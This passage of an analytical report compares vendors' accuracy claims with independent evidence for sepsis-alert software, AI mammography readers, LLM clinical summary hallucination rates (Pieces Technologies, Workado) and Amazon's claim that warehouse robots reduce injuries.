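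Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem of live alerts by hiding the scores from clinicians, but their results still depended on the definition of sepsis. For the same model and patients, the AUC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to grade hospitals, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. Under Sepsis-3, removing predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics made no difference, but removing those made after the first lactate order cut the AUC to 0.75. Lactate was the first order in nearly half of Michigan's sepsis cases, so some of the revised model's accuracy may still come from clinicians' suspicions.

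The revised model still produces many false alarms. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms, it would have triggered an alert in 21% of Mass General Brigham's encounters, and 11% of those involved sepsis. Those shares are close to the original model's at Michigan, but the revised model caught 82% of sepsis cases, compared with the original's 33%.

The model may perform worse in everyday use than these figures suggest, because they judge each stay by its highest score, while staff have to deal with each alert as it comes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at three Massachusetts hospitals, using the revised model without local training. The AUC was 0.86 when judged by highest scores. When judged hour by hour on whether recent scores predicted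 sepsis in the next eight hours, it was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Other teams tested locally trained versions prediction by prediction and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over horizons of four to eight hours, so 0.62 is probably pessimistic for a hospital that trains the model first.

None of these studies can show whether the revised model finds sepsis that clinicians would never have noticed. When researchers apply the Sepsis-3 definition to hospital records, they count an infection only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed is therefore counted as not having it, and an alert for that patient is counted as a false alarm. No one has yet measured the revised model's effect on deaths. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, while more than 100 organisations were still using the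 original.

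## Software that reads mammograms, 1998 to 2026

Software for reading mammograms (breast X-rays) has a longer record than sepsis alerts. Companies have sold two generations of it, and researchers have tested both in routine use. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Most European programmes have two people read it separately and settle disagreements through a further review, called arbitration.

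Developers mostly publish how well the software performs on its own. Women benefit only if radiologists find more cancers, or find them sooner, when they use it. The software's performance on its own has often differed greatly from radiologists' results with it.

### Computer-aided detection

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a computer-aided detection (CAD) program made by R2 Technology. CAD marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

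The best-known evidence for computer-aided detection (CAD) came from a community breast centre in Plano, Texas, where Freer and Ulissey followed 12,860 women and published the results in 2001. Radiologists recorded a decision without the software's marks, then looked at them and decided again. Checking the marks raised the number of cancers found by 19.5% and the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7%. Timothy Freer told a radiology conference that no other technology had increased detection by 20% at one time, CancerNetwork reported. The 19.5% figure, which came from doctors who used the software and not from R2, became the usual argument for buying CAD.

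Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, raised its payment for computer-aided detection (CAD) in 2002. Radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001 and for 74% of screening mammograms covered by Medicare in 2008.

The first large test of routine use came from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network of mammography registries. It covered 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities started using R2's program during that time, so the study could compare their results before and after. Federal agencies and the American Cancer Society paid for the study, and one author owned shares in R2.

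Only 156 women at the seven facilities had cancer after the switch to CAD, too few to settle whether the software helped. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covered 625,625 digital mammograms from the same network, from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists read 495,818 of them with CAD. The National Cancer Institute paid for the study. Lehman had also received grants from GE Healthcare, which makes mammography machines.

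| | Seven facilities before CAD | Same facilities after CAD | 2003–2009, without CAD | 2003–2009, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.98 | 2.63 | 3.05 | 2.91 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |

Neither study found the claimed increase of about 20% in detection. The retained-share formula for rate ratios also works for detection rates. Lehman and colleagues' adjusted ratio of 0.99 gives a retained share of ln(0.99) / ln(1.195), or about −0.06, which is effectively zero. The interval around the ratio (0.84 to 1.15) gives retained shares from about −1 to 0.8, which is a wide range but excludes the full 20% increase.

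In both studies, radiologists using CAD detected more ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells that are still confined to the milk ducts and often grow slowly) and slightly fewer invasive cancers. The differences in invasive cancers could be chance.

### Why the extra cancers disappeared

The Plano study's one-fifth increase in detection amounts to only about eight extra cancers among 12,860 women, assuming a typical detection rate of about four per 1,000. Its design also gave every mammogram a second look, which may find some cancers even without the software's marks.

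The bigger problem was the number of false marks. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, if the 20% figure were correct, for every 1,000 women CAD would reveal one cancer that the radiologist would otherwise miss and place 2,000 to 4,000 marks on harmless tissue. To benefit, the radiologist would have to act on the one useful mark and dismiss the thousands of others.

At the seven early facilities, radiologists responded to the marks, and the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%. That meant about 157 extra recalls for each extra cancer found, compared with roughly 20 in Plano. By 2003–2009 radiologists seem to have been ignoring most marks, since they recalled 8.7% of women when they used CAD and 9.1% when they didn't. Lehman and colleagues also cite a large laboratory study in which the marks had no effect on radiologists' readings.

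CAD may even have led radiologists to miss cancers. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without it, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup, and radiologists may have used CAD on the harder cases. An earlier experiment found that radiologists were less likely to report a visible lesion if the software had left it unmarked.

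CAD did better in Britain. A randomised trial there, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), compared one reader using CAD with the usual two readers and concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative. This is consistent with the American studies, because CAD could help make up for the lack of a second reader in Britain without helping American radiologists, who already worked alone, find more cancers. Despite those studies, American insurers were paying more than $400 million a year for CAD by 2015.

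### Deep-learning readers on old mammograms

The second generation uses deep learning. Engineers train a neural network on many mammograms with known outcomes, so it learns to recognize cancer without hand-written rules. The network usually gives each mammogram a score for how likely cancer is.

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled 14 studies covering 1.2 million examinations and found an average AUC of 0.89 for the software alone. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, was 0.73 to 0.96. That range runs from poor to excellent, so the average is little help to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software. Newer studies did not report higher accuracy than older ones.

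Google's system shows how much results can change between a test on stored images and live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google staff, tested the system on the mammograms of 115,973 women screened by five British services in 2015 and 2016. The services had followed the women for 39 months, so the researchers also knew about cancers that the original readers had missed, both those diagnosed between screenings (interval cancers) and those found at the next screening (next-round cancers). The software caught 54.1% of all the cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader, but cleared slightly fewer healthy women (94.3% against 95.2%).

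The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 new cases in London in 2023 without showing the results to clinicians. Its AUC was still 0.98, counting only cancers found at that screening. But at the alarm threshold chosen from older data, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. If the clinics had been using the system, they would have had two to three times the expected number of alarms in its first weeks.

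### When readers overrule the software

Kelly and colleagues estimated that replacing the second human reader with the software would raise detection by 18% to 20% before arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what happens after arbitration. They used mammograms from two of the five services and asked 22 readers to arbitrate 8,732 cases under each centre's normal rules. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a British public funder, paid for the study, and some authors worked for Google.

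| Share of cancers caught | Two people, before arbitration | Person and AI, before arbitration | Two people, after arbitration | Person and AI, after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 99.1% | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 32.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| All (723) | 55.7% | 65.4% | 48.0% | 49.2% |

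Before arbitration, a person paired with AI caught 17% more cancers than two people did, which matches the estimate. After arbitration, the pair with AI caught 2.5% more, a difference that could be chance. On a log scale, the share of the gain that remained is ln(1.025) / ln(1.174), or 0.15, with a range from just below zero to 0.4.

As with CAD, people dismissed most of the software's useful warnings, but this time they often had a reason. The arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI recalls. Independent experts had marked where the cancer was in 84 of those cases, and in 36 of the 84 the software had highlighted the wrong place, so an arbitrator who checked the highlighted area would have seen no cancer there. Overruling the other 48 was a real loss. Warren and colleagues suggest that software that explained its recalls better might persuade more readers.

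The study does support a claim about reduced workload. With the AI, total reading time fell by an estimated 40%, even though arbitrations rose by 53%. Sensitivity was no worse, and slightly more of the healthy women were correctly cleared.

### Sweden's randomised trial

The strongest evidence for the second generation comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The Swedish Cancer Society, Sweden's regional cancer centres and the Swedish government paid for it. The trial used the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara software, which scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could also see the software's marks.

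In the first published results, from the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. In the full trial, radiologists with AI found 6.4 per 1,000 against 5.0 without it, or 29% more (95% interval 9% to 51%), and did 44% fewer readings.

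Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good for patients, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A better test is whether fewer women develop an interval cancer after a clear mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported that final result:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
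|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was no worse than standard reading, which they defined in advance as leading to at most 20% more interval cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI-supported reading, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading therefore narrowly met that standard, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

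The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the AI group had had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 like the other group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, and there were about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, or roughly seven extra cancers found for each interval cancer avoided. The other six may be cancers that the next screening would have found anyway, in which case finding them earlier could still be a benefit, or cancers that would never have caused trouble. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), favored the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.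 Results from the women's next screening would be better evidence.

MASAI also illustrates that radiologists can miss cancers the software flags. In a Norwegian test on past mammograms, the version of Transpara that MASAI used gave its top score to 45% of the mammograms that preceded an interval cancer (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, 2026). If it had flagged the same share in Sweden and radiologists had caught all of those cancers, interval cancers would have fallen by nearly half, not by 12%. A newer version did no better on interval cancers, although it gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening.

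The trial tested software working with radiologists in one country's programme, where two readers are standard. It did not test software reading alone, screening with a single reader as in the United States, or whether fewer women die. The trial has no retained share because there was no company forecast to compare it with.

### Other programmes and England's new trial

Other studies have also found more cancers with AI, but their evidence is less clear than MASAI's. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled three randomised or paired trials, including MASAI, and found 13% more cancers with AI, with an interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. Five non-randomised studies gave 22% more (8% to 37%). The largest of these, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), covered 463,094 women in Germany. Ciurescu and colleagues note that the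 larger, more precise gains come from the weaker study designs. This would be expected if the radiologists or clinics using AI differed from the others in ways that also affect detection.

England began a much bigger trial in November 2026. The £10 million study will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It may be large enough to settle whether AI reduces interval cancers. An 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction requires roughly 1,900 interval cancers across two equal groups, and MASAI had about 175. The British services in Kelly and colleagues' study had 2.9 interval cancers per 1,000 women, which in 700,000 women would be about 2,000. That is only just enough, provided the trial splits the women evenly and follows them until their next screening.

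Another approach is to give women a further test if the software rates them as high-risk, so that nobody has to find the cancer on the same mammogram. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial of this approach, ScreenTrustMRI. Among women with clear mammograms whom the software rated as high-risk, those who also had an MRI scan had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who didn't. Much of that benefit comes from the MRI, which finds cancers that mammograms miss, but the software's ratings determined who was offered it.

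### How often radiology software loses accuracy elsewhere

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) gives a base rate for imaging software in general, including but not limited to breast screening. The study, which had no outside funding, covered 86 algorithms that researchers had tested both on the developer's own data and on data from elsewhere. On the outside data, 70 (81%) did worse, 42 (49%) scored at least 0.05 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, and 21 (24%) scored at least 0.10 lower.

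For an algorithm with an AUC of 0.90 on its developer's data, losing 0.05 means a retained share of 0.88, and losing 0.10 means 0.75. About half of such algorithms would therefore have a retained share of at least 0.88, and about a quarter would have 0.75 or less. The AUC of Epic's sepsis model, which isn't imaging software, fell by between 0.13 and 0.20 in its first outside test, which would put it in the worst quarter.

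The size of the loss was hard to predict. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* reported that algorithms developed on more images, or on images from more hospitals, did not hold up significantly better. Some algorithms improved on outside data, but Yu and colleagues warn that this can happen when the outside images are unusually easy or contain clues such as text printed on the scan. The true losses may also be larger than those in the review, which could include only published tests.

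A smaller review, *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* (2022), found a pooled AUC of 0.93 in studies using the developers' data and 0.90 in those using outside data. Accuracy at a fixed alarm setting can fall further. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) found that sensitivity stayed above 85% in most outside tests, while the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell by as much as 24%. In London, Google's software also kept finding cancers but raised too many alarms.

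For many products on the market, nobody has published even this much. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed studies of 173 products certified for sale in Europe as of March 2023. They found at least one for 66%, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. Only 31% of the 173 had a study of whether the product changed doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs. Of the 421 papers new since the 2020 review, 45% were independent of the company selling the product and 16% followed patients forward in time. They note that trials like MASAI are still concentrated in breast imaging, so a hospital buying software for chest or brain scans will usually have only an accuracy figure, often from a study with ties to the seller.

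## A claimed hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000

Researchers testing the sepsis and mammography software could compare each prediction with a diagnosis, even if they argued about how to define it. Software that writes text is harder to check. Hospitals now use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to summarise patients' records and draft notes from recorded consultations. These models sometimes hallucinate, stating something their source doesn't support. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a case in which a model summarising a patient's chart wrote "severe" instead of "moderate" aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. A doctor who relied on that word could have chosen the wrong treatment.

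Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that writes summaries of hospital patients for doctors, nurses and case managers. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024 Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, announced a settlement with the company over its accuracy claims.

### The settlement

At least four major Texas hospitals were sending patient data to Pieces in real time, according to a press release from the Texas Attorney General (2024). The Attorney General's investigators concluded that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The press release contains no measured error rate or account of how the investigators reached that conclusion.

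Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy, explain more clearly how it describes their performance, and make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on them. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable risks, and about misuses that make errors or harm more likely. The agreement lasts five years, although the attorney general can end it after one if Pieces asks. Pieces paid no penalty, according to its statement in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*.

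Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it reported its hallucination rate accurately. It also complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. The settlement doesn't resolve whether the figure was accurate, because Pieces made a voluntary commitment and no court ruled on the question.

### What the number would need

An earlier press release makes the figure harder to interpret. When Pieces Technologies (2023) announced its millionth summary, it gave a severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%", a hundred times higher than the later claim. The top of the same release gives the rate as "<.001", with no percent sign and without the word "severe". As a fraction, .001 equals 0.1%, so the two figures agree. With a percent sign added, it would be 1 per 100,000, the number Texas objected to. Pieces may have improved its software enough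 to cut the rate a hundredfold in about a year, or someone may have misread the decimal as a percentage.

The risk to patients also depends on whether the rate is per summary or per sentence. Pieces' chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said in 2023 that the company was on track for less than one severe error per million summaries, which suggests that it counted by the summary. Pieces had written more than a million summaries for about 72,000 patients, or about 14 each. At 1 per 100,000 summaries, about 1 patient in 7,000 would have a severe error in their summaries. If the rate were per sentence and each summary had about 30 sentences, about 1 patient in 240 would.

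Pieces credited its low rate partly to "human-in-the-loop supervision", so it may have counted only errors that remained after people had corrected the drafts. The rate would then be a fair measure of errors in what hospitals receive, but not of how often the model makes things up.

The 2023 release doesn't define "severe" or identify who decided which errors qualified. Doctors' judgements of severity can be hard to predict. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor, Jost and colleagues asked doctors at the University of California, Davis to rate errors in AI-drafted notes from 0 to 5. One doctor gave a 3 to a false statement that a patient was on methadone. Another gave a 5 to a false statement that a patient should continue their current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Each doctor knew the patient, so both ratings may be reasonable, but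 different doctors could have reversed them.

By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe error, or about 474,000 if reviewers find one. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) described their study as the largest manual evaluation of AI-written clinical notes at the time, with 50 doctors and 450 notes. The Davis doctors needed a median of 38 seconds just to fill in the rating form. At that speed, the forms for 300,000 summaries would take more than 3,000 hours, not counting the time to compare each summary with the patient's record.

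The reviewers would also have to be almost perfect. If they missed half the severe errors, they would need to check twice as many summaries. If they wrongly marked 1 good summary in 10,000 as severely wrong, they would record about 30 severe errors in 300,000 summaries even if there were none. Automated checkers aren't accurate enough to do the job alone. In a benchmark cited in *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the best checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written hospital summaries.

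Pieces said it had generated 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, so it had plenty of material to check. But using summaries every day doesn't count as checking them. A hospital executive quoted in the 2023 release took the low percentage of edits by clinicians as a sign of quality, though it could also mean that few clinicians read the summaries carefully. At Davis, doctors made no changes to 15% of the drafts that had editing data.

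### Rates that researchers have measured

The closest measurements come from other products, mostly AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note.

Asgari and colleagues, who work on such a product, tested 18 versions of their prompts and workflow with GPT-4, each on 25 acted consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence of the notes with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

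For *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025), Draper, Cox and colleagues played eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes. Four doctors rated each error's severity from 1 to 5, and an average of 4 or more counted as severe.

Taylor and colleagues studied real visits. The scribe drafted 7,545 notes in two months of 2024, and the doctors who had seen the patients rated 356 of them, usually within hours of the visit.

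A pilot at Stanford is the closest comparison for Pieces, because it covered summaries of hospital stays. Eleven hospital doctors used the tool, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for ten weeks (TechTarget, *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*). They were free to ignore the summaries (Stanford, 2026), but they used the text in 57% of 384 discharges. The safety ratings below come from epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026).

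| Study | Material checked | Who judged it | Hallucinations | Serious hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences in 450 notes | Two doctors per sentence | 191 sentences (1.5%) | 84 sentences (0.65%) |
| Draper and colleagues | 56 notes | Researchers, with four doctors rating severity | About 16 | About 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes | The doctor who saw the patient | 41 notes (11.5%) | 9 notes (2.5%) |
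| Stanford | 100 summaries | Doctors using the tool | – | No summary judged likely to cause severe harm |

The counts for Draper and colleagues are calculated from their published percentages. Stanford's result of zero in 100 is encouraging but compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is 3,000 times the rate Pieces advertised.

In the first row, the 84 major hallucinations affected 0.65% of sentences, but 19% of notes if each was in a different note. A company could truthfully advertise either number. The average also includes some failed experiments. One version, which first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, while one of the best produced only 1.

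### Why the rates don't compare

Researchers disagree about what a hallucination is. If software wrote "severe" where the source said "moderate", Asgari and colleagues would count that as a hallucination because the source doesn't support it. Draper and colleagues would call it a factual inaccuracy, since they reserve "hallucination" for information with no basis in the recording. Taylor and colleagues have a separate category for real statements that the software misattributed.

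Inferences are harder still to classify. Suppose a doctor and patient discuss continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, and the note mentions diabetes, which nobody said aloud. Abridge, an AI scribe vendor, treats that as a reasonable inference, but a reviewer who requires explicit support would mark it as an error. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), written by a vendor's researchers, argues that the strict approach ignores how clinicians reason. Fox and colleagues report that, on the same notes, treating reasonable inferences as supported changed the share flagged by a factor of nearly four.

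Fox and colleagues also measured how much the reviewer's standard affected their own results. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models proposed possible errors, and a panel of two other AI reviewers, with a third to break ties, rejected every one it could defensibly reject. By that standard, 31.3% of notes had at least one error, including omissions. A doctor on the research team upheld 20 of 21 errors the panel had accepted, but also judged nine out of nine rejected ones to be real errors, so 31.3% is probably an underestimate.

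They then gave one of the AI reviewers a more lenient instruction that no longer required it to reject every proposed error it could. With the same model, notes and settings, the share of proposed errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard.

Doctors' notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' own notes for the same visits. Reporting only the rate for AI notes makes the software look worse than it is.

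Differences like these help explain why published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. They probably don't explain the gap between those studies and the Pieces figure. Changing the standard moved the results above by factors of about three to nine, but the Davis rate of 2.5% for serious hallucinations is 2,500 times what Pieces advertised. The Pieces figure could still be right if its software is far better than these tools, if people corrected most errors before anyone counted them, or if "severe" meant something much narrower than it did at Davis. Pieces also worked from hospital records instead of recorded conversations. For these reasons, the other studies don't disprove its claim.

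Even a correct hallucination rate would leave out many of the dangerous errors. In the study by Draper and colleagues, 84% of errors were omissions, such as a medication that the patient mentioned and the note left out. Omissions were less likely than other errors to be severe, but they were so common that they made up 60% of the severe errors.

### A claim that could be tested

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, brought a case in April 2025 over a claim that was much easier to check. Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a program that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC (2025), Workado advertised more than 98% accuracy "across all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The complaint cited independent testing that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content.

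The explanation is similar to the one for medical software that fails at a new hospital. Workado said it had developed the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the complaint, the model had learned only from academic abstracts and text written by ChatGPT (Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025)). CyberScoop reported that Workado had taken the model from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, rather than training it. The detector may have worked well on academic writing, but Workado's claim wasn't limited to that.

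The final order, which the FTC approved on 28 August 2025, bars Workado from advertising the detector's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence.

If half the test texts were by people and half by AI, guessing would get 50% right, and the formula for diagnostic tools gives a retained share of (0.53 − 0.5) / (0.98 − 0.5), or 0.06. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* similarly quotes the FTC's consumer-protection director calling the detector "no better than a coin toss". However, Inside Global Tech says the test used only AI-generated text. In that case, 53% is the share of AI text the detector caught, and its overall accuracy would also depend on how often it labelled human writing as AI-generated. The 0.06 is therefore provisional, but the advertised 98% does not hold up in either case.

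A tester can choose texts whose authors are known, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is right. A hundred texts would be enough to tell 98% accuracy from 53%. Checking Pieces' claim would take thousands of times as many summaries, and experts would have to agree on what counts as severe. The claim therefore stays unscored until Pieces publishes the unit it counts errors by, its definition of "severe" and the number of summaries that people checked.

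The lower the error rate a company advertises, the more checking it takes to score the claim, so the boldest claims are the least likely to be scored. An average discount based on scored claims would therefore come mostly from more modest ones, and might be far too small for a figure like 1 in 100,000. Enforcement cases can make the average discount too large, because regulators tend to pursue claims that already look false. Workado's near-zero score, though good evidence about Workado, is therefore weak evidence about AI companies in general.

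## Amazon's claim that warehouse robots reduce injuries

Workplace injuries are easier to count than severe hallucinations. American warehouses with 20 or more employees must report their injuries each year to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator. OSHA publishes the figures for each site, so outsiders can check much of what a company says about injuries.

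Amazon has said for years that its warehouse robots prevent injuries. In its robotic warehouses, low machines carry tall racks of goods to workers standing at fixed stations, so workers no longer walk the aisles. Jeff Wilke, then one of two chief executives under Jeff Bezos, said in 2019 that robots made the job safer. He gave no number, so this report does not score his claim. In 2023 Amazon wrote that it had always been confident that robots would improve safety, and that it had been right, because injury rates in 2022 were lower at its robotic sites. In another statement that year, it said that sites without robots had 18% more recordable injuries and 21% more lost-time injuries for the same hours worked. By those figures, robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries and 17% fewer lost-time injuries (rate ratios of 0.85 and 0.83).

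A recordable injury needs more than first aid or keeps someone from doing their normal job. The injury rate is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Lost-time injuries are recordable injuries that keep a worker at home for at least a day. After a light-duty injury, the worker still comes in but can't do their usual job. Amazon's critics call both kinds "serious", while Amazon says lost-time injuries are the better measure of serious harm. Much of the dispute about robots concerns light-duty injuries.

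### What Amazon's internal records showed

The first large check was *Amazon's robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020), by the investigative news outlet Reveal. Reveal had obtained Amazon's internal safety reports and weekly injury numbers for more than 150 warehouses from 2016 to 2019. Among warehouses of the most common type, which ship small and medium-sized items, the rate of lost-time and light-duty injuries was more than 50% higher at those with robots than at those without.

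The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, reached a similar result for 2019. It found 7.9 of these injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites, 54% more than at the others, according to Anway, a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor. The coalition's unions want to organise workers, but both analyses rely on Amazon's own injury records.

The records also showed that Amazon had missed its own targets of cutting its injury rate by 20% in 2018 and by 5% in 2019. The rate rose in both years. The missed targets show that Amazon knew its injury rate was rising when Wilke praised the robots, though they don't count as safety claims because they were internal goals.

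Amazon didn't respond to Reveal's finding about robotic sites before publication. Afterwards it denied misleading anyone and said Reveal had mischaracterised the safety metric, as Carrier Management reported. Amazon explained its objection in a 2023 statement, saying that OSHA doesn't define light-duty injuries as serious and that these injuries include strains that leave someone able to do most of their usual tasks.

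The objection to the word "serious" is fair, but many of these injuries are not trivial. In 2024 the average light-duty case at Amazon involved about 58 days of restricted work, based on counts in the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025). Amazon also told senators that it began recording injuries more thoroughly in 2016, which could explain some of the rise over time. That change wouldn't explain a gap between robotic and other warehouses unless the robotic ones recorded injuries more thoroughly than the rest.

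### How a safer machine can lead to more injuries

Workers in Amazon's older warehouses often walked 10 to 20 miles a day on concrete floors. The robots removed that walking but brought goods to workers much faster. Reveal found that Amazon had expected workers to pick about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones. Repeating the same reach or twist at that rate leaves muscles little time to recover. In 2018 Amazon's own safety staff attributed 74% of injuries among workers who stored and picked goods at robotic sites to ergonomic problems such as repetition and bending.

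An internal Amazon study called Project Elderwand estimated that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before the risk of lower-back injury rose, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. With an hour of breaks, that is about 215 movements an hour. If each item takes one such movement, a picker working at 400 items an hour would reach that total in under five hours.

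The *Post* was reporting on *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), which the majority staff of the Senate's health and labor committee (HELP), chaired by Bernie Sanders, wrote after an 18-month investigation. Workers at robotic sites told the staff that Amazon expected them to pick as many as 450 items an hour. Amazon never adopted Elderwand's limit, and the committee says the reason was its likely effect on customers.

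Amazon replied that Elderwand had tested forced breaks as a way to slow the work and reduce strains, and that the breaks hadn't worked, which doesn't address the limit. Amazon also says its expectations are reasonable because it bases them on what each site's workers are achieving, adjusted for the season, but a target set that way can rise whenever the workers speed up.

The choice of exposure measure matters here too. Suppose a robotic warehouse ships twice as many parcels per hour worked as a traditional one and has 50% more injuries per hour. It would have 25% fewer injuries per parcel. A company could truthfully advertise that figure, even though its workers would face a higher risk in each hour on the job. Amazon bases its published injury rates on hours worked, the right measure for a claim about making jobs safer.

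### Does the pace of work cause the injuries?

Injuries rise at Amazon's busiest times of year. In 2019, rates of lost-time and light-duty injuries were highest in the weeks of Prime Day (its summer sale) and Cyber Monday, although Amazon had said publicly that rates didn't increase at these times. Longer shifts and inexperienced staff might explain these week-long spikes, but permanent differences between warehouses can't. Amazon extends shifts from 10 to 12 hours during these periods, and before Prime Day that year it brought 1,200 to 2,000 seasonal workers into each robotic site in one north-eastern region.

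During the pandemic in 2020, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining workers for missing speed requirements and gave them more time off. A second internal study, Project Soteria, found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and recommended keeping them. Senior leaders refused, citing concerns about productivity and on-time delivery. Recordable injuries at Amazon's warehouses fell from 9.0 per 100 workers in 2019 to 6.6 in 2020, then rose to 7.6 in 2021.

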